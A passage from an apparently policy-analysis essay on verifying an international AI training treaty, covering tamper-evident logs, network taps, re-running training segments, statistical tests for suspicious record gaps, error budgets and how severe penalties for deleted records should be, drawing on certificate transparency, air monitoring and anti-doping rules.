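The proofs can't reveal tampering if only the operator has the root. The operator could delete record five, rebuild the tree and present 79 as the original root. Crosby and Wallach therefore treat whoever runs the log as completely untrusted. Whoever adds an event must immediately pass the new root to auditors. Some auditor must check each root against earlier ones, and at least one auditor must be honest.

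An operator might also keep two versions of the log, one with record five and one without, and show them to different people. Each version would pass every test on its own, but the auditors can expose this by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues require the log's operator to sign each root along with the time and the number of entries, so two conflicting signed roots prove misbehavior. The signature also protects the operator, because a hostile verifier can't invent a root and accuse the operator of abandoning it.

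In an AI agreement, the verifier would hold the signed roots. It would be safer if several outside witnesses also stored each root and checked that it extends the last one. If the operator insisted that it had sent a root and the verifier denied receiving it, a neutral witness could settle the dispute. Witnesses don't need to see any job records. At one root every ten minutes, a year of roots would take up 1.7 megabytes.

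Two rival states could also act as witnesses for each other. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) proposes linking the histories of services that distrust each other. For example, an American log could include the latest root from a Chinese log every hour, and vice versa. To rewrite Monday's entries, an operator would then have to change a root that its rival had already recorded.

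### An entry for every interval

If a log records only jobs, a verifier can't tell a night when nothing ran from a night when jobs ran but nobody logged them. An agreement can fix this by requiring an entry at fixed intervals, even if the entry is "nothing ran". A missing entry then breaks the rule, and the verifier can see this without knowing what the chips were doing. Certificate logs follow a similar rule. According to Laurie and colleagues, a log with no new certificates must sign its old root again with a new timestamp.

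An operator could still log "nothing ran" for an hour when it was training a forbidden model. But that would be a specific false statement, which power meter readings or a fingerprint of model weights might contradict. If it left the hour blank instead, it could blame a software fault.

The operator can freely rewrite entries until their root reaches someone else, so the interval between roots also limits how much it can change unnoticed. In ten minutes, 10,000 H100s can perform 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the 10²² threshold for approval in MIRI's draft treaty. With 100,000 chips, the operator would have to send a root every 100 seconds to keep the computation in each interval within that threshold.

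### Committing first and answering questions later

So far the operator's own software has written the log. Under Cankaya's 2026 draft, the verifier's network taps create the commitments instead. Their logic is fixed, so nobody can reprogram them. The procedure has five steps:

1. A tap copies the passing traffic and hashes it in groups of packets. It does not interpret the traffic, so one hash may cover half a file.
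2. An optical splitter, a simple piece of fused glass fiber, sends each hash to both sides, and both store it. Each side notes the arrival time itself, because a tap could hide stolen information in the last digits of a timestamp.
3. The operator recomputes the hash from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The operator keeps the traffic itself, known as the plaintext, and writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which job.
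5. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must enter the matching plaintext into the sealed checking environment, and fails outright if it is missing.

Because the taps send hashes at fixed intervals, the verifier would notice if the hashes stopped. An operator who silenced a tap to hide traffic would therefore also have to forge believable hashes in its place. The operator might instead block hashes on their way to the verifier. Cankaya suggests that the taps could sign running roots, so that a missing hash would be detectable from the next root, but leaves this as a question for other engineers.

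The chance that n random challenges find at least one bad record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the share of records that are missing or false. Cankaya points out that the number of challenges needed for a given p does not depend on the size of the data center. But an agreement with a fixed training limit is concerned with an absolute amount of computation, which is a smaller share of a larger cluster's work. On 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 28 hours, or 0.3 percent of a year. If the operator deleted or falsified the records for those hours, the verifier would need about 950 challenges for a 95 percent chance of hitting one (assuming that each record covers an equal amount of chip time). On 100,000 chips it would need about 9,500.

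Parts of this system already exist in other industries. Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, time-stamp and capture stock exchange traffic. But nobody has built the whole system, and some components, such as a hard-wired filter that strips hidden messages from network traffic, do not exist yet.

Tapping cables also works better for monitoring customer requests than for monitoring training. Requests enter and leave through the tapped cables, while most training traffic stays inside the cluster. To monitor training, the verifier would have to put the whole cluster inside one tapped boundary or tap the much faster internal cables, probably by sampling them at random.

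### False and missing entries

A log can contain false entries even if all its proofs are valid. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious user can insert garbage data, and their proofs guarantee only that nobody changes it afterwards. If the scheduler recorded 28 hours of forbidden training as a customer chat service, the entry would hash correctly and stay in the log permanently.

The tree also contains nothing about chips that never reported to it. An operator could train on a cluster it had left out of the inventory or run a cable around the tap. One reader of the forum version of Cankaya's draft argued that such a system needs chip tracking that both sides trust, because otherwise a government could build data centers the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, calling this an important earlier problem that the draft does not try to solve.

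Even so, a false entry is riskier for the operator in a tamper-evident log, because the operator has to commit to it within minutes and can't revise it when new evidence appears. Comparing two logs can also expose a false entry. Another forum reader suggested matching the hash of data leaving one monitored data center with the hash of data arriving at the next. An operator that falsified the record at one end would then have to falsify it at the other.

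### Re-running parts of a training run

For a training run, the verifier can test whether the record is true with proof of learning, the method described earlier of re-running the training between neighboring checkpoints. Jia and colleagues proposed it in 2021. As Shavit describes it, the verifier first checks that the starting weights look random. A re-run segment then passes if

‖W − W′‖ < ε,

where W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the re-run one and the bars measure the distance between them. The tolerance, ε, depends on how many training steps lie between the checkpoints and how much the hardware varies.

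Results vary across hardware because chips round, which makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. These differences accumulate over many steps. Honest operators would therefore fail a check with a tight tolerance, but loosening the tolerance would leave room for forgery.

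In the earlier example, a 116-day run on a thousand H100s with hourly checkpoints has 2,784 segments. Re-running 60 of them at random takes about 2 percent of the original computation, or 25 days on a trusted cluster of 100 similar chips. If 5 percent of the segments are false, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false segment. If only one is false, the chance is about 2 percent. The verifier should therefore not rely on random choice alone. Jia and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb for choosing which segments to check.

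Shavit's stricter version of the test must work against an operator that knows the true transcript. It must run quickly and accept almost every honest transcript, but nobody should be able to reliably get a substantially different transcript accepted without using at least a set amount of computing time. Forged transcripts have passed early versions of the test, and Shavit knew of no version with proven security.

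Forgery is harder if the operator commits to its settings and training data before the run begins. Shavit suggests that the chip log a hash of them at that point. The operator can't yet know which weights the chip will later save as a fingerprint, so it can't prepare a false transcript that leads to them. This is harder to do for reinforcement learning, where a model often produces its own training data during the run. The operator could perhaps commit to each batch of data as the model produces it, using the frequent roots described above.

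Much of the progress Cankaya reports from 2025 and 2026 is in re-running finished models. Verde, a 2025 system, controls the order of additions so that several types of Nvidia chip give identical results. DiFR, also from 2025, allows for small differences and tests statistically whether the declared model produced the answer.

In a 2026 paper, Cankaya aims for an exact match. The operator needs mostly the same records as for replaying training, plus the number of requests the model processed together, which changes as the model runs. An emulator can then repeat the arithmetic on different hardware, including its rounding errors. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but has not yet made the emulator efficient.

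AI companies also have their own reasons to want repeatable results. Cankaya notes that the code for running DeepSeek V4 is fully deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, and attributes this to the need for stable training.

A zero-knowledge proof could eventually replace re-running. It lets the operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. In a test on a 13-billion-parameter model, proving one pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an A100 chip. That is a few thousand times as long as the pass should take, but checking passes at random would reduce the number of proofs needed. Three thousand proofs would occupy one A100 for about 28 days. However, these proofs use whole numbers and do not yet reproduce a chip's rounding exactly.

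Methods for checking training records are still less developed than those for finished models. A forum critic accepted Cankaya's case for finished models but argued that training can't be spot-checked with little compute, because each step depends on the state left by the one before. Saved checkpoints provide that state, so spot checks are possible, but each one takes the cluster an hour or a day. An agreement signed now could require operators to keep training transcripts, but for now a careful forgery might still go undetected.

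### A log spoiled by one bit

An honest operator's log can also fail a check. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes a failure in Yeti 2022, a certificate log run by DigiCert. On 30 June 2021, a monitoring program raised an alarm because the root it had computed from its download of the first 65,569,149 entries did not match the root DigiCert had signed.

Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, tried flipping each bit of its correct hash in turn, and found that one of the altered hashes matched the one in the tree. Ayer's original message to other specialists gives both hashes, which differ only in the first of their 32 bytes (183 in one and 182 in the other). DigiCert confirmed that one bit of the entry had changed before the company signed the root.

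That single bit made the log unusable. DigiCert could have repaired it only by finding a certificate that matched the wrong hash, which is practically impossible, or by signing a second root for the same number of entries, which is what a dishonest operator would do. An older log, Nimbus 2018, had returned the wrong entries, but its tree was sound, so its operator could correct them.

Website users noticed nothing because browsers require each certificate to carry receipts from several logs. An AI agreement could similarly require two logs on separate machines. Comparing the machines' hashes before anyone signs the root would probably catch an error like Yeti's.

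Ayer counts seven other certificate logs that failed before Yeti 2022. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, DeBlasio (2022) reports database failures that DigiCert could not repair. In *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announces the retirement of another log after "unrecoverable errors". A verifier should therefore expect some broken proofs from operators that have done nothing wrong.

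The proofs showed exactly which bit of Yeti 2022 was wrong, but not why. Ayer thought the most likely cause was a hardware error, perhaps from a cosmic ray, but an employee who deliberately flipped the same bit would have left the same mismatch. Finding a cause takes evidence from outside the tree, which the operator usually holds. For example, when a log called Oak 2022 gave some entries timestamps that were days or weeks too late, its operators traced the fault to a database move in December 2021 (Gable 2022, *Oak 2022*).

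## Can accidental loss be told from deletion?

A verifier can use hashes to tell which record is missing, but not why it is missing. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem in a 2026 draft. Because of it, the verifier can't safely excuse every fault or punish every fault.

The draft suggests that engineers first test the system to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. It also suggests that the two sides agree in advance on a procedure of increasing disclosure that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. Cankaya leaves the details open and asks readers for lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological verification.

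Verifiers probably won't be able to tell accidental loss from deletion in every case. Cankaya notes that attackers can practice in secret on a replica of the verification system. An operator could likewise rehearse a storage failure until the damage looked genuine, so a verifier may learn little from examining one broken disk. Researchers in other fields have learned more by studying many gaps together.

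### Air monitors that stop before bad air

American state and local governments run the monitors that show whether their own air meets federal standards, and violations lead to expensive restrictions. A monitor may typically miss up to 25 percent of its required samples each quarter. Federal regulators ignore the missing days, so skipping a polluted day lowers the average. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tend to stop when local officials expect pollution.

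The researchers started with an air pollution monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse. In September 2013 it collected nothing for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. During those days, officials closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing huge traffic jams. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. That may be right, since the monitor stopped three days before the lanes closed.

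Mu and colleagues examined how often the monitor produced data around 21 pollution alerts, rather than trying to explain that one gap. Local governments issue these alerts based on their own forecasts. The monitor normally produced data on 88 percent of days. That figure was 10 percentage points lower in the week around an alert, and almost 29 points lower on the alert day and the day before. To test whether chance could explain the drop, the researchers repeated the measurement with 5,000 sets of 21 random alert dates. Only 1.4 percent of the random sets gave a difference as large as the real one.

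They then ran the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, using data from 2004 to 2015. About 159 had a pattern that would be unusual at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would have produced about 68, so many of the monitors may have been flagged by chance. The evidence about the group is stronger, because the surplus came from monitors that recorded less around alerts rather than more, and 14 metropolitan areas contained 60 percent of the flagged monitors. In Phoenix, 23 of 86 monitors were flagged, while Chicago and Philadelphia had many monitors but very few flagged ones. Counties that already violated the standards were also more likely to have flagged monitors.

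The researchers also checked some innocent explanations. Three machine-learning methods that used weather data predicted missing days no better than always guessing "not missing". EPA staff suggested that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance before the pollution arrived. Mu and colleagues replied that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks. Such timing is a good reason to change the maintenance schedule, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to hide pollution.

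Nearby monitors gave a rough estimate of the missing readings. At the flagged monitors, fine-particle pollution would have exceeded the level of the annual standard on about 23 percent of the missing days, and high readings would have been more common than on recorded days. The other monitors showed no such difference. In the version published in 2026, Mu and colleagues also consider using satellite measurements to discourage strategic gaps.

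### Fishing vessels that go silent

Many fishing vessels carry a transponder that broadcasts their position to prevent collisions. When one goes silent, the crew may have switched it off, or satellites may have missed its signal. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (2022), using data from 2017 to 2019.

They first discarded the gaps that technical problems could most easily explain. These included gaps within 50 nautical miles of shore, where signals interfere with one another and reception switches between land stations and satellites. They also included gaps shorter than 12 hours and gaps in places where satellites picked up ten or fewer positions a day from a typical vessel. They counted a remaining gap as deliberate only if the vessel's signal had been coming through well, with a threshold of 14 positions in the 12 hours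 before it went silent.

Welch and colleagues chose this threshold by testing several rules on labeled examples from another satellite company. Of the gaps that the chosen rule marked as deliberate, 86 percent really were deliberate. The rule also wrongly marked 3.7 percent of the innocent gaps. In the full data, it found 55,368 suspected deliberate gaps, which hid up to 6 percent of the vessels' activity. If the 86 percent figure also holds there, nearly 8,000 of those gaps were technical faults. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* describes a later use of the same method.

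Many of the deliberate gaps were probably lawful. Tuna vessels often stopped transmitting near pirates. Trawlers off Alaska also stopped, but a separate government system that they are not allowed to switch off still tracked them, so they were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. One vessel turned off its main transponder but left another transmitting on its fishing gear. The second signal showed it meeting a cargo ship to transfer its catch, and both ships had permission for the transfer. But the *Oyang 77* stopped transmitting nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and the authorities charged it with fishing illegally inside them.

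Deliberate deletion does not by itself prove a forbidden training run, because an AI operator might switch off a log for other reasons, such as protecting classified work or stopping a leak.

### Tests for gaps in training records

A verifier could borrow the random-date method to test the timing of gaps in the records. Before looking at the gaps, it must list the days when the operator had most reason to hide something, such as the week after new chips arrived or the days before an announced inspection. If it made the list afterwards, it could find a reason to suspect almost any date.

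Suppose the listed days make up a tenth of the year, and five of a cluster's six gaps fall on them. If the gaps were randomly timed, the chance of at least five falling on listed days would be less than 6 in 100,000. But a single randomly timed gap has a one in ten chance of falling on a listed day, and no statistical method can make that stronger evidence. Since one long gap can be enough for a forbidden run, the timing test can expose only operators that cheat repeatedly. At the 5 percent level, it would also wrongly flag about 12 of 250 honest clusters.

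Power readings allow a comparison like the one with nearby air monitors. If a random fault stopped the log, the chips should have used about as much power during the gap as in similar logged hours. Suppose a cluster's customer traffic normally drops at night, but its power use stays at the daytime level on each night without logs. That would be suspicious but not conclusive, because heavy work can overload a logging system. The verifier should check whether high load, heat or software updates also predict gaps at clusters it has good reason to trust.

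A bad update can erase logs at every company that uses the same software, so simultaneous gaps among unrelated operators point to a fault. If three sites belonging to one company lose their logs on the same night while running different software, it becomes more likely that management ordered the deletion.

Losing two independent copies is stronger evidence of deletion than losing one. Suppose each copy has a 0.1 percent chance of being lost in a given month (an invented figure). If the losses are unrelated, then across 250 clusters, a cluster will lose both copies in the same month about once every 333 years. But if 5 percent of losses have a cause that destroys both copies, such as a shared administrator account or a fire in a shared building, a double loss will happen about once every seven years. The verifier has to know what the copies had in common before treating a double loss as proof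 of deletion.

A company that stores a second copy of the records can also lose its independence over time. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studied a Chinese reform that moved control of air monitoring stations from local governments to firms chosen by the central government. Local governments then bought more from the firms that monitored them, and a monitoring firm's chance of winning such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5 percent. After these purchases, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6 percent, but Fisman and colleagues found no change in satellite measurements. An AI agreement should therefore forbid the company that stores the second copy from selling other services to the operator.

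Combining the tests requires judgment, and anti-doping rules offer a useful way to organize it. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 International Standard for Results Management*, software compares an athlete's biological measurements with the range expected for that athlete. An unusual result goes to an expert who doesn't know the athlete's name and who considers how likely the measurements would be with doping and without it. Experts could review gaps in training records the same way, without knowing which country the cluster is in.

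In the earlier example, 12 of the 41 operators with gaps were violators, or 29 percent. Suppose power use looks wrong in half of the violators' gaps but only one in 20 of the honest operators' gaps. The chance that an operator is a violator then rises to about 81 percent if its power use looks wrong and falls to about 18 percent if it looks normal. A timing test could change the figure again, but the experts must not count the same evidence twice, since heavy use just before an inspection might make an honest cluster fail both tests.

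### An error budget that shrinks as clusters grow

Some gaps will remain unexplained after all these tests, so the agreement also needs an error budget for lost records. The agreed limit on the fault rate in Cankaya's draft protects the operator, because the verifier's equipment could leak one bit of secret information each time it deliberately caused a fault. The error budget would use the same idea to protect the verifier.

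As with the power-plant rules, a percentage of the year would be too lax. One percent is 87.6 hours, in which 10,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. A budget stated in FLOP instead gives each cluster its own limit in hours:

allowed hours = budget ÷ (chips × 3,600 × 10¹⁵).

The table uses a budget of 10²³ FLOP a year, a tenth of the ceiling.

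| Chips | Possible computation in 1% of a year | Hours allowed by a budget of 10²³ FLOP | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 28 hours | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 hours | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 17 minutes | 0.003% |

Each site can't have its own budget of this size, however. A country with 50 clusters of 10,000 chips would have a total of 5 × 10²³ × 10 = 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for five forbidden runs. It could train at one site during a gap, copy the checkpoint to another site and continue there during the next gap. The partial penalties that Baker and colleagues propose are aimed at similar tactics, but a budget can deal with this one by adding up the missing time everywhere in the country:

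sum over all sites of (chips × missing hours) × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≤ national budget.

With 500,000 chips and a national budget of 10²³ FLOP, the average chip may lose only 200 seconds of records a year. Dividing the chips among more sites doesn't change this figure.

Honest operators would almost certainly lose more, so the verifier should count against the budget only the computation that other evidence can't explain. A gap of three and a half hours on 10,000 chips could hide 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the entire national budget. The best bound from the power study described earlier was 5.9 percent of capacity. If power readings and re-run work leave that much unexplained, only 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP counts against the budget, and the country could have 13 such gaps a year. A government that wanted to allow for more accidents could install better meters instead of asking for a larger budget.

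The budget should cover any 12 consecutive months. If it reset every January, an operator could use one year's allowance in December and the next a few days later. Even with a rolling budget, an operator could save the checkpoint and resume training it each year. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP this way would take about ten years if the budget were a tenth of the ceiling, but could take little more than one year if it were half. This is a good reason for a small budget, and declared runs close to the ceiling would need an even smaller one because a gap in the records could hide an extension of them.

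An operator that stays within the budget should avoid a penalty but still face the tests. The Jersey City monitor recorded data on 88 percent of days, well above the required 75 percent, but its gaps still fell suspiciously often around pollution alerts. Predictable gaps are especially easy to exploit. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to study places that monitored air on a fixed schedule of one day in six, and found significantly worse air on the unmonitored days. Operators need some downtime to maintain their logging systems, but the verifier could choose the hour at short notice or require the chips to be off during maintenance.

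### Three failures in twelve months

Sport has a simpler limit, based on the number of failures and not on an estimate of what each one could have hidden. Certain athletes must tell anti-doping authorities where to find them so that testers can arrive unannounced. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, which takes effect in January 2027, keeps the existing rule that any three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months are a violation, even without proof that the athlete took drugs.

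The procedure gives athletes several chances to explain. The responsible organization should notify the athlete within 14 days of an apparent failure and set a reasonable deadline for a reply. An athlete who failed to file information must supply it within the time the notice allows, which is at most 48 hours, or risk another failure. If the athlete doesn't reply in time, the organization records the failure. Failures still count if the athlete moves to another organization's testing pool.

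If a case reaches a hearing, WADA's standard requires the organization to prove all three recorded failures again, and the panel isn't bound by what officials decided earlier. The WADA code sets the standard of proof above a balance of probability but below proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the panel accepts only two failures, there is no violation, but those two can still count with a later one.

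A similar count for data centers would catch operators that keep losing records through carelessness. Suppose an honest operator's cluster averages one reportable gap every two years, and the gaps are unrelated. The chance of three or more gaps in a given year is about 1.4 percent. If the cluster averages one gap a year, the chance is 8 percent, so negotiators would need real loss rates before choosing a threshold of three.

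The count of gaps can't replace the FLOP budget, because one long gap on a large cluster can hide a whole forbidden run, while three ten-second gaps hide almost nothing. The count also has to apply to each cluster separately, because a national count would punish countries for having many data centers. A country with 50 clusters that each average one gap every ten years has an 88 percent chance of at least three gaps in a year. An agreement could use both limits, with a national budget for the training that gaps could hide and a count of gaps at each cluster. The count should stay with a cluster when its owner sells or renames it.

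### A duty to report gaps

Both limits depend on the verifier knowing about the gaps. The verifier will notice at once if a log's regular hashes stop arriving, but a lost training transcript could go unnoticed for months, until someone asks for it. The agreement should therefore require operators to check their stored records regularly and report any loss they find.

Existing laws set a range of deadlines for reporting incidents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to report personal data breaches, including accidental loss and destruction, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A data center that loses customers' stored prompts may already have to report the loss. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers serious incidents at important companies, including cloud providers and data centers. The SEC requires listed companies to disclose major cyber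 incidents, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover AI safety incidents.

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| GDPR | 72 hours after the company becomes aware of the breach |
| NIS2 | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month later |
| SEC disclosure rule | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
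| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour deadline to 96 hours. Even 72 hours would be too long for the first notice of a gap in training records, because evidence that could explain the gap, such as Kubernetes events, may disappear much sooner. The logging system should therefore stop all routine deletion automatically as soon as it detects a gap.

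After that, the staged deadlines of NIS2 would work well. The operator could send a short warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final explanation within a month. The deadlines should run from the first missed hash or the discovery of the loss, whichever comes first. If they ran only from discovery, an operator could delay its report by not checking for losses.

The first warning needs to say only which records are missing, which chips they covered and whether logging works again. The fuller report should add:

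- the earliest and latest times at which the gap could have started and ended
- the work that the operator believes was running
- every person and program with permission to delete the records
- recent changes to the software or hardware
- surviving copies, meter readings and other evidence
- the most computation that the gap could have hidden.

Operators should be free to correct honest mistakes in these reports, such as the wrong start date in the Cloud.gov case. Punishing such mistakes would encourage operators to report late or say as little as possible.

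The operator must also keep what remains of the damaged system. Engineers normally want to replace a failed disk and reinstall the software to get the machines running again, which can destroy the evidence. They could put the old disk under seal and copy the server's memory and settings before restarting it. They should also save login and building-entry records. A forensic laboratory might then find signs of a deletion command, although a well-rehearsed deletion might leave none.

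An operator that promptly reports a gap in its records deserves some credit, but violators can report promptly too. The verifier could reduce the penalty for losing the record and leave a first small gap out of the cluster's count of gaps. It should never reduce the FLOP charged to the national budget, because a prompt report doesn't change how much training the gap could have hidden. If the verifier finds a gap that the operator knew about and didn't report, it could charge the full worst-case figure and refuse to reduce it later.

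The number of reported gaps will probably rise when the duty begins. *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance* (Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton, 2026) found that an American program for facilities that discharge pollution made their reports more complete and reduced discharges, but also increased reported violations. A verifier that sees more gaps in the first year should not assume that operators have become more careless or dishonest. It could use that year to measure normal losses before the count of gaps takes effect.

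Losses caused by outsiders need separate treatment. If hackers erase an operator's logs, the gap could hide as much training as any other, so the verifier still needs to investigate it. But counting it against a country's ordinary allowance for lost records would let a rival government use up that allowance by attacking the country's data centers. The agreement could count these losses separately and require extra inspections but impose no penalty, provided the operator hands over evidence of the attack and had met agreed security standards. A government might fake an attack on its own data center to qualify for this exception, so a neutral laboratory should examine the evidence.

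The verifier may also have caused the loss, for instance with a faulty network tap. Under the WADA code, if an athlete shows that officials broke the rules for notifying or locating athletes, and that this could reasonably have caused the missed test, the officials must prove that it didn't. The same rule should apply when an AI operator finds a fault in the verifier's equipment. The verifier should have to keep its own broken equipment for inspection too.

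## How severe should the agreed consequence be?

The agreement has to specify the consequence of a missing record even if nobody can establish why it is missing. A light consequence lets an operator hide a forbidden training run by deleting the records and accepting a small penalty, but a heavy one punishes honest operators whose disks break.

### When deletion pays

Suppose a government has trained a forbidden model and must decide whether to keep the records of the run. A proven breach would cost it D. If complete records would expose the breach with probability q, keeping them costs qD on average. Deleting them costs G, the consequence that the agreement attaches to a gap. The violator therefore gains by deleting whenever

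G < qD.

Suppose D = 100 and q = 0.8 (invented figures, in arbitrary units). A violator that keeps its records expects to lose 80, so G must be at least 80 to remove the incentive to delete them. If G is only 20, deleting the records cuts the expected loss to 20. Any forbidden model worth more than 20 is then worth training, even though the treaty appears to threaten a loss of 100.

Raising G above 80 achieves nothing more in this example. The violator keeps its records and accepts an expected loss of 80, while honest operators lose more from each accident.

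The condition assumes that nothing else would expose the breach once the records are gone. If power meters, leaks or chip fingerprints would still do so with probability r, and the two penalties add up, deletion costs G + rD. The smallest sufficient consequence is then

G = (q − r)D.

With r = 0.5, a consequence of 30 is enough.

### What honesty costs

An honest operator also loses G for every accidental gap that it can't explain. If G is 80 and the operator has two gaps a year and can explain 90 percent of them, it expects to lose 2 × 0.1 × 80 = 16 a year. It would lose nothing in most years and 80 about once every five years. The table shows what reduces this expected loss.

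| Situation | Gaps a year | Share explained | G | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 90% | 80 | 16 |
| Better backups | 0.2 | 90% | 80 | 1.6 |
| Easier rebuttal | 2 | 99% | 80 | 1.6 |
| Other evidence would expose half of breaches | 2 | 90% | 30 | 6 |
| All three improvements | 0.2 | 99% | 30 | 0.06 |

Better backups don't change a violator's choice, because a violator still loses 80 for deleting a log. Easier rebuttal doesn't change it either, as long as violators can't use it. Suppose a lenient panel accepts honest operators' explanations 95 percent of the time and violators' explanations half the time. G must then rise to 160 to keep a violator's expected loss at 80, and an honest operator's expected loss is again 2 × 0.05 × 160 = 16 a year. Rebuttal should therefore be made easier by giving honest operators better evidence, such as readings from the verifier's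 own meter, because lowering the standard of proof doesn't help.

More meters can also raise fears of spying. Daley describes a loop in which governments restrict monitoring because of these fears, which leaves doubt about compliance and leads to demands for more monitoring. Backups that stay with the operator reveal nothing to the verifier, so governments should find them easier to accept.

### Research on destroyed evidence

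*Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006), a legal study of the same choice in ordinary law enforcement, starts from the observation that a penalty discourages a violation but gives those who still commit it more reason to hide it. The deletion condition works the same way. If negotiators double D to 200 and leave G at 80, a violator loses 160 by keeping the records but only 80 by deleting them. So if they raise the penalty for forbidden training, they also need to raise the penalty for gaps.

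Sanchirico doubts that penalties for cover-ups work well on their own, because they also encourage offenders to conceal the cover-up. An engineer who would have deleted a training log may now also delete the command history that shows the deletion. Sanchirico prefers investigative procedures that exploit people's mental limits and the fragility of conspiracies. In a data center, these might include interviewing engineers separately and sending hashes off-site every few minutes, before anyone has worked out a consistent false story.

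Some economists are less skeptical of severe penalties. Langlais, in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, finds that the largest possible fine is efficient if offenders' efforts to avoid detection respond more to how often fines are imposed than to how large they are. It is unknown whether that holds for governments hiding training runs.

*Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico, 2004) argues that rules on destroyed evidence should also be judged by how they shape behavior beforehand. On that view, a consequence of 80 is right even when a gap makes a breach only 29 percent likely, as in the earlier Bayes example, because anything less would encourage deletion. A consequence of 29 would seem fairer if the only aim were to match the penalty to the probability of guilt. But if the threat of 80 works, violators stop deleting records, and most of the operators who receive this penalty are honest. The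 case for severity therefore depends on how well the backups and the rebuttal procedure protect honest operators.

Violators could also avoid creating records. That may be difficult for large organizations, since some illicit activities depend on records. A large training run also depends on them, because engineers can hardly manage one without job lists and checkpoints. For such cases, Jennings (2024) suggests discouraging people from producing the records that make the activity possible and encouraging them to keep any they do produce, although the two policies seem to contradict each other. An agreement could forbid both creating undeclared checkpoints and deleting any that exist.

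### Arguments against severity

The first objection is that an honest operator might lose its logs and its backup in the same fire and face the full penalty of 80. The best reply is to choose consequences that the parties can reverse. Daley's examples are enhanced inspection and suspending reciprocal market access. If the logs turn up a year later, the parties can restore market access, although the operator's country won't recover the lost trade.

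Violators might also switch to forgery. Suppose the verifier catches 30 percent of forged records and a caught forger loses 100. A forger then loses 30 on average, so a violator facing a G of 80 will forge its records instead of deleting them. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* finds more generally that deterring some forms of avoidance doesn't necessarily reduce avoidance when offenders have other forms that the law can't punish. To raise a forger's average loss to 80 through punishment alone, a caught forger would have to lose about 267, which may be more than any treaty can impose. If better checks caught 80 percent of forgeries, a loss of 100 would be enough.

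That paper lists not creating incriminating evidence among the things that the law often can't punish. A record-keeping duty stops parties from escaping punishment this way, provided the agreement treats failing to write a log the same as deleting one.

Governments may also refuse to join. A state with 50 clusters, each at the starting point in the table, would have ten unexplained gaps a year. It would expect to lose 800 a year, eight times the penalty for a proven breach, and no sensible government would sign on those terms. With better backups and easier rebuttal, the same state would have one unexplained gap every ten years and expect to lose 8 a year. The severe consequence should therefore not apply until measured rates of record loss have fallen that far.

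Finally, adjudicators may be unwilling to impose the stated consequence. If violators expect a panel to halve a G of 80, they expect to lose only 40 by deleting records, which makes deletion worthwhile again. American prosecutors had some trouble of this kind after the Enron accounting scandal. Sanchirico recounts that a federal commission effectively doubled the sentence for substantial obstruction in 2003, and that officials pointed to the convictions of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, the businesswoman Martha Stewart and the banker Frank Quattrone. Higher courts later found faulty jury instructions in the Andersen and Quattrone cases. The obvious response is to fix the consequence in advance, and an anti-doping case shows how far that can work.

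### The Moscow laboratory

In 2016 two reports commissioned by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) exposed a Russian doping scheme in which the Moscow anti-doping laboratory reported athletes' positive samples as clean. WADA wanted the laboratory's database, known as LIMS, and the raw data behind it to prosecute the athletes. Russian authorities refused access for years, saying that investigators had sealed the data for a criminal case (WADA, 2021). In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the database with results from January 2012 to August 2015.

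Under a deal reached in September 2018, WADA reinstated Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, which it had declared non-compliant in 2015. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's award in *WADA v. RUSADA* (2020) sets out the two conditions. RUSADA and the Russian sports ministry had to get WADA an authentic copy of the data by 31 December 2018 and complete any re-testing of stored samples by 30 June 2019. WADA told both in writing that these requirements were "critical" under compliance rules in force since April 2018, and neither objected.

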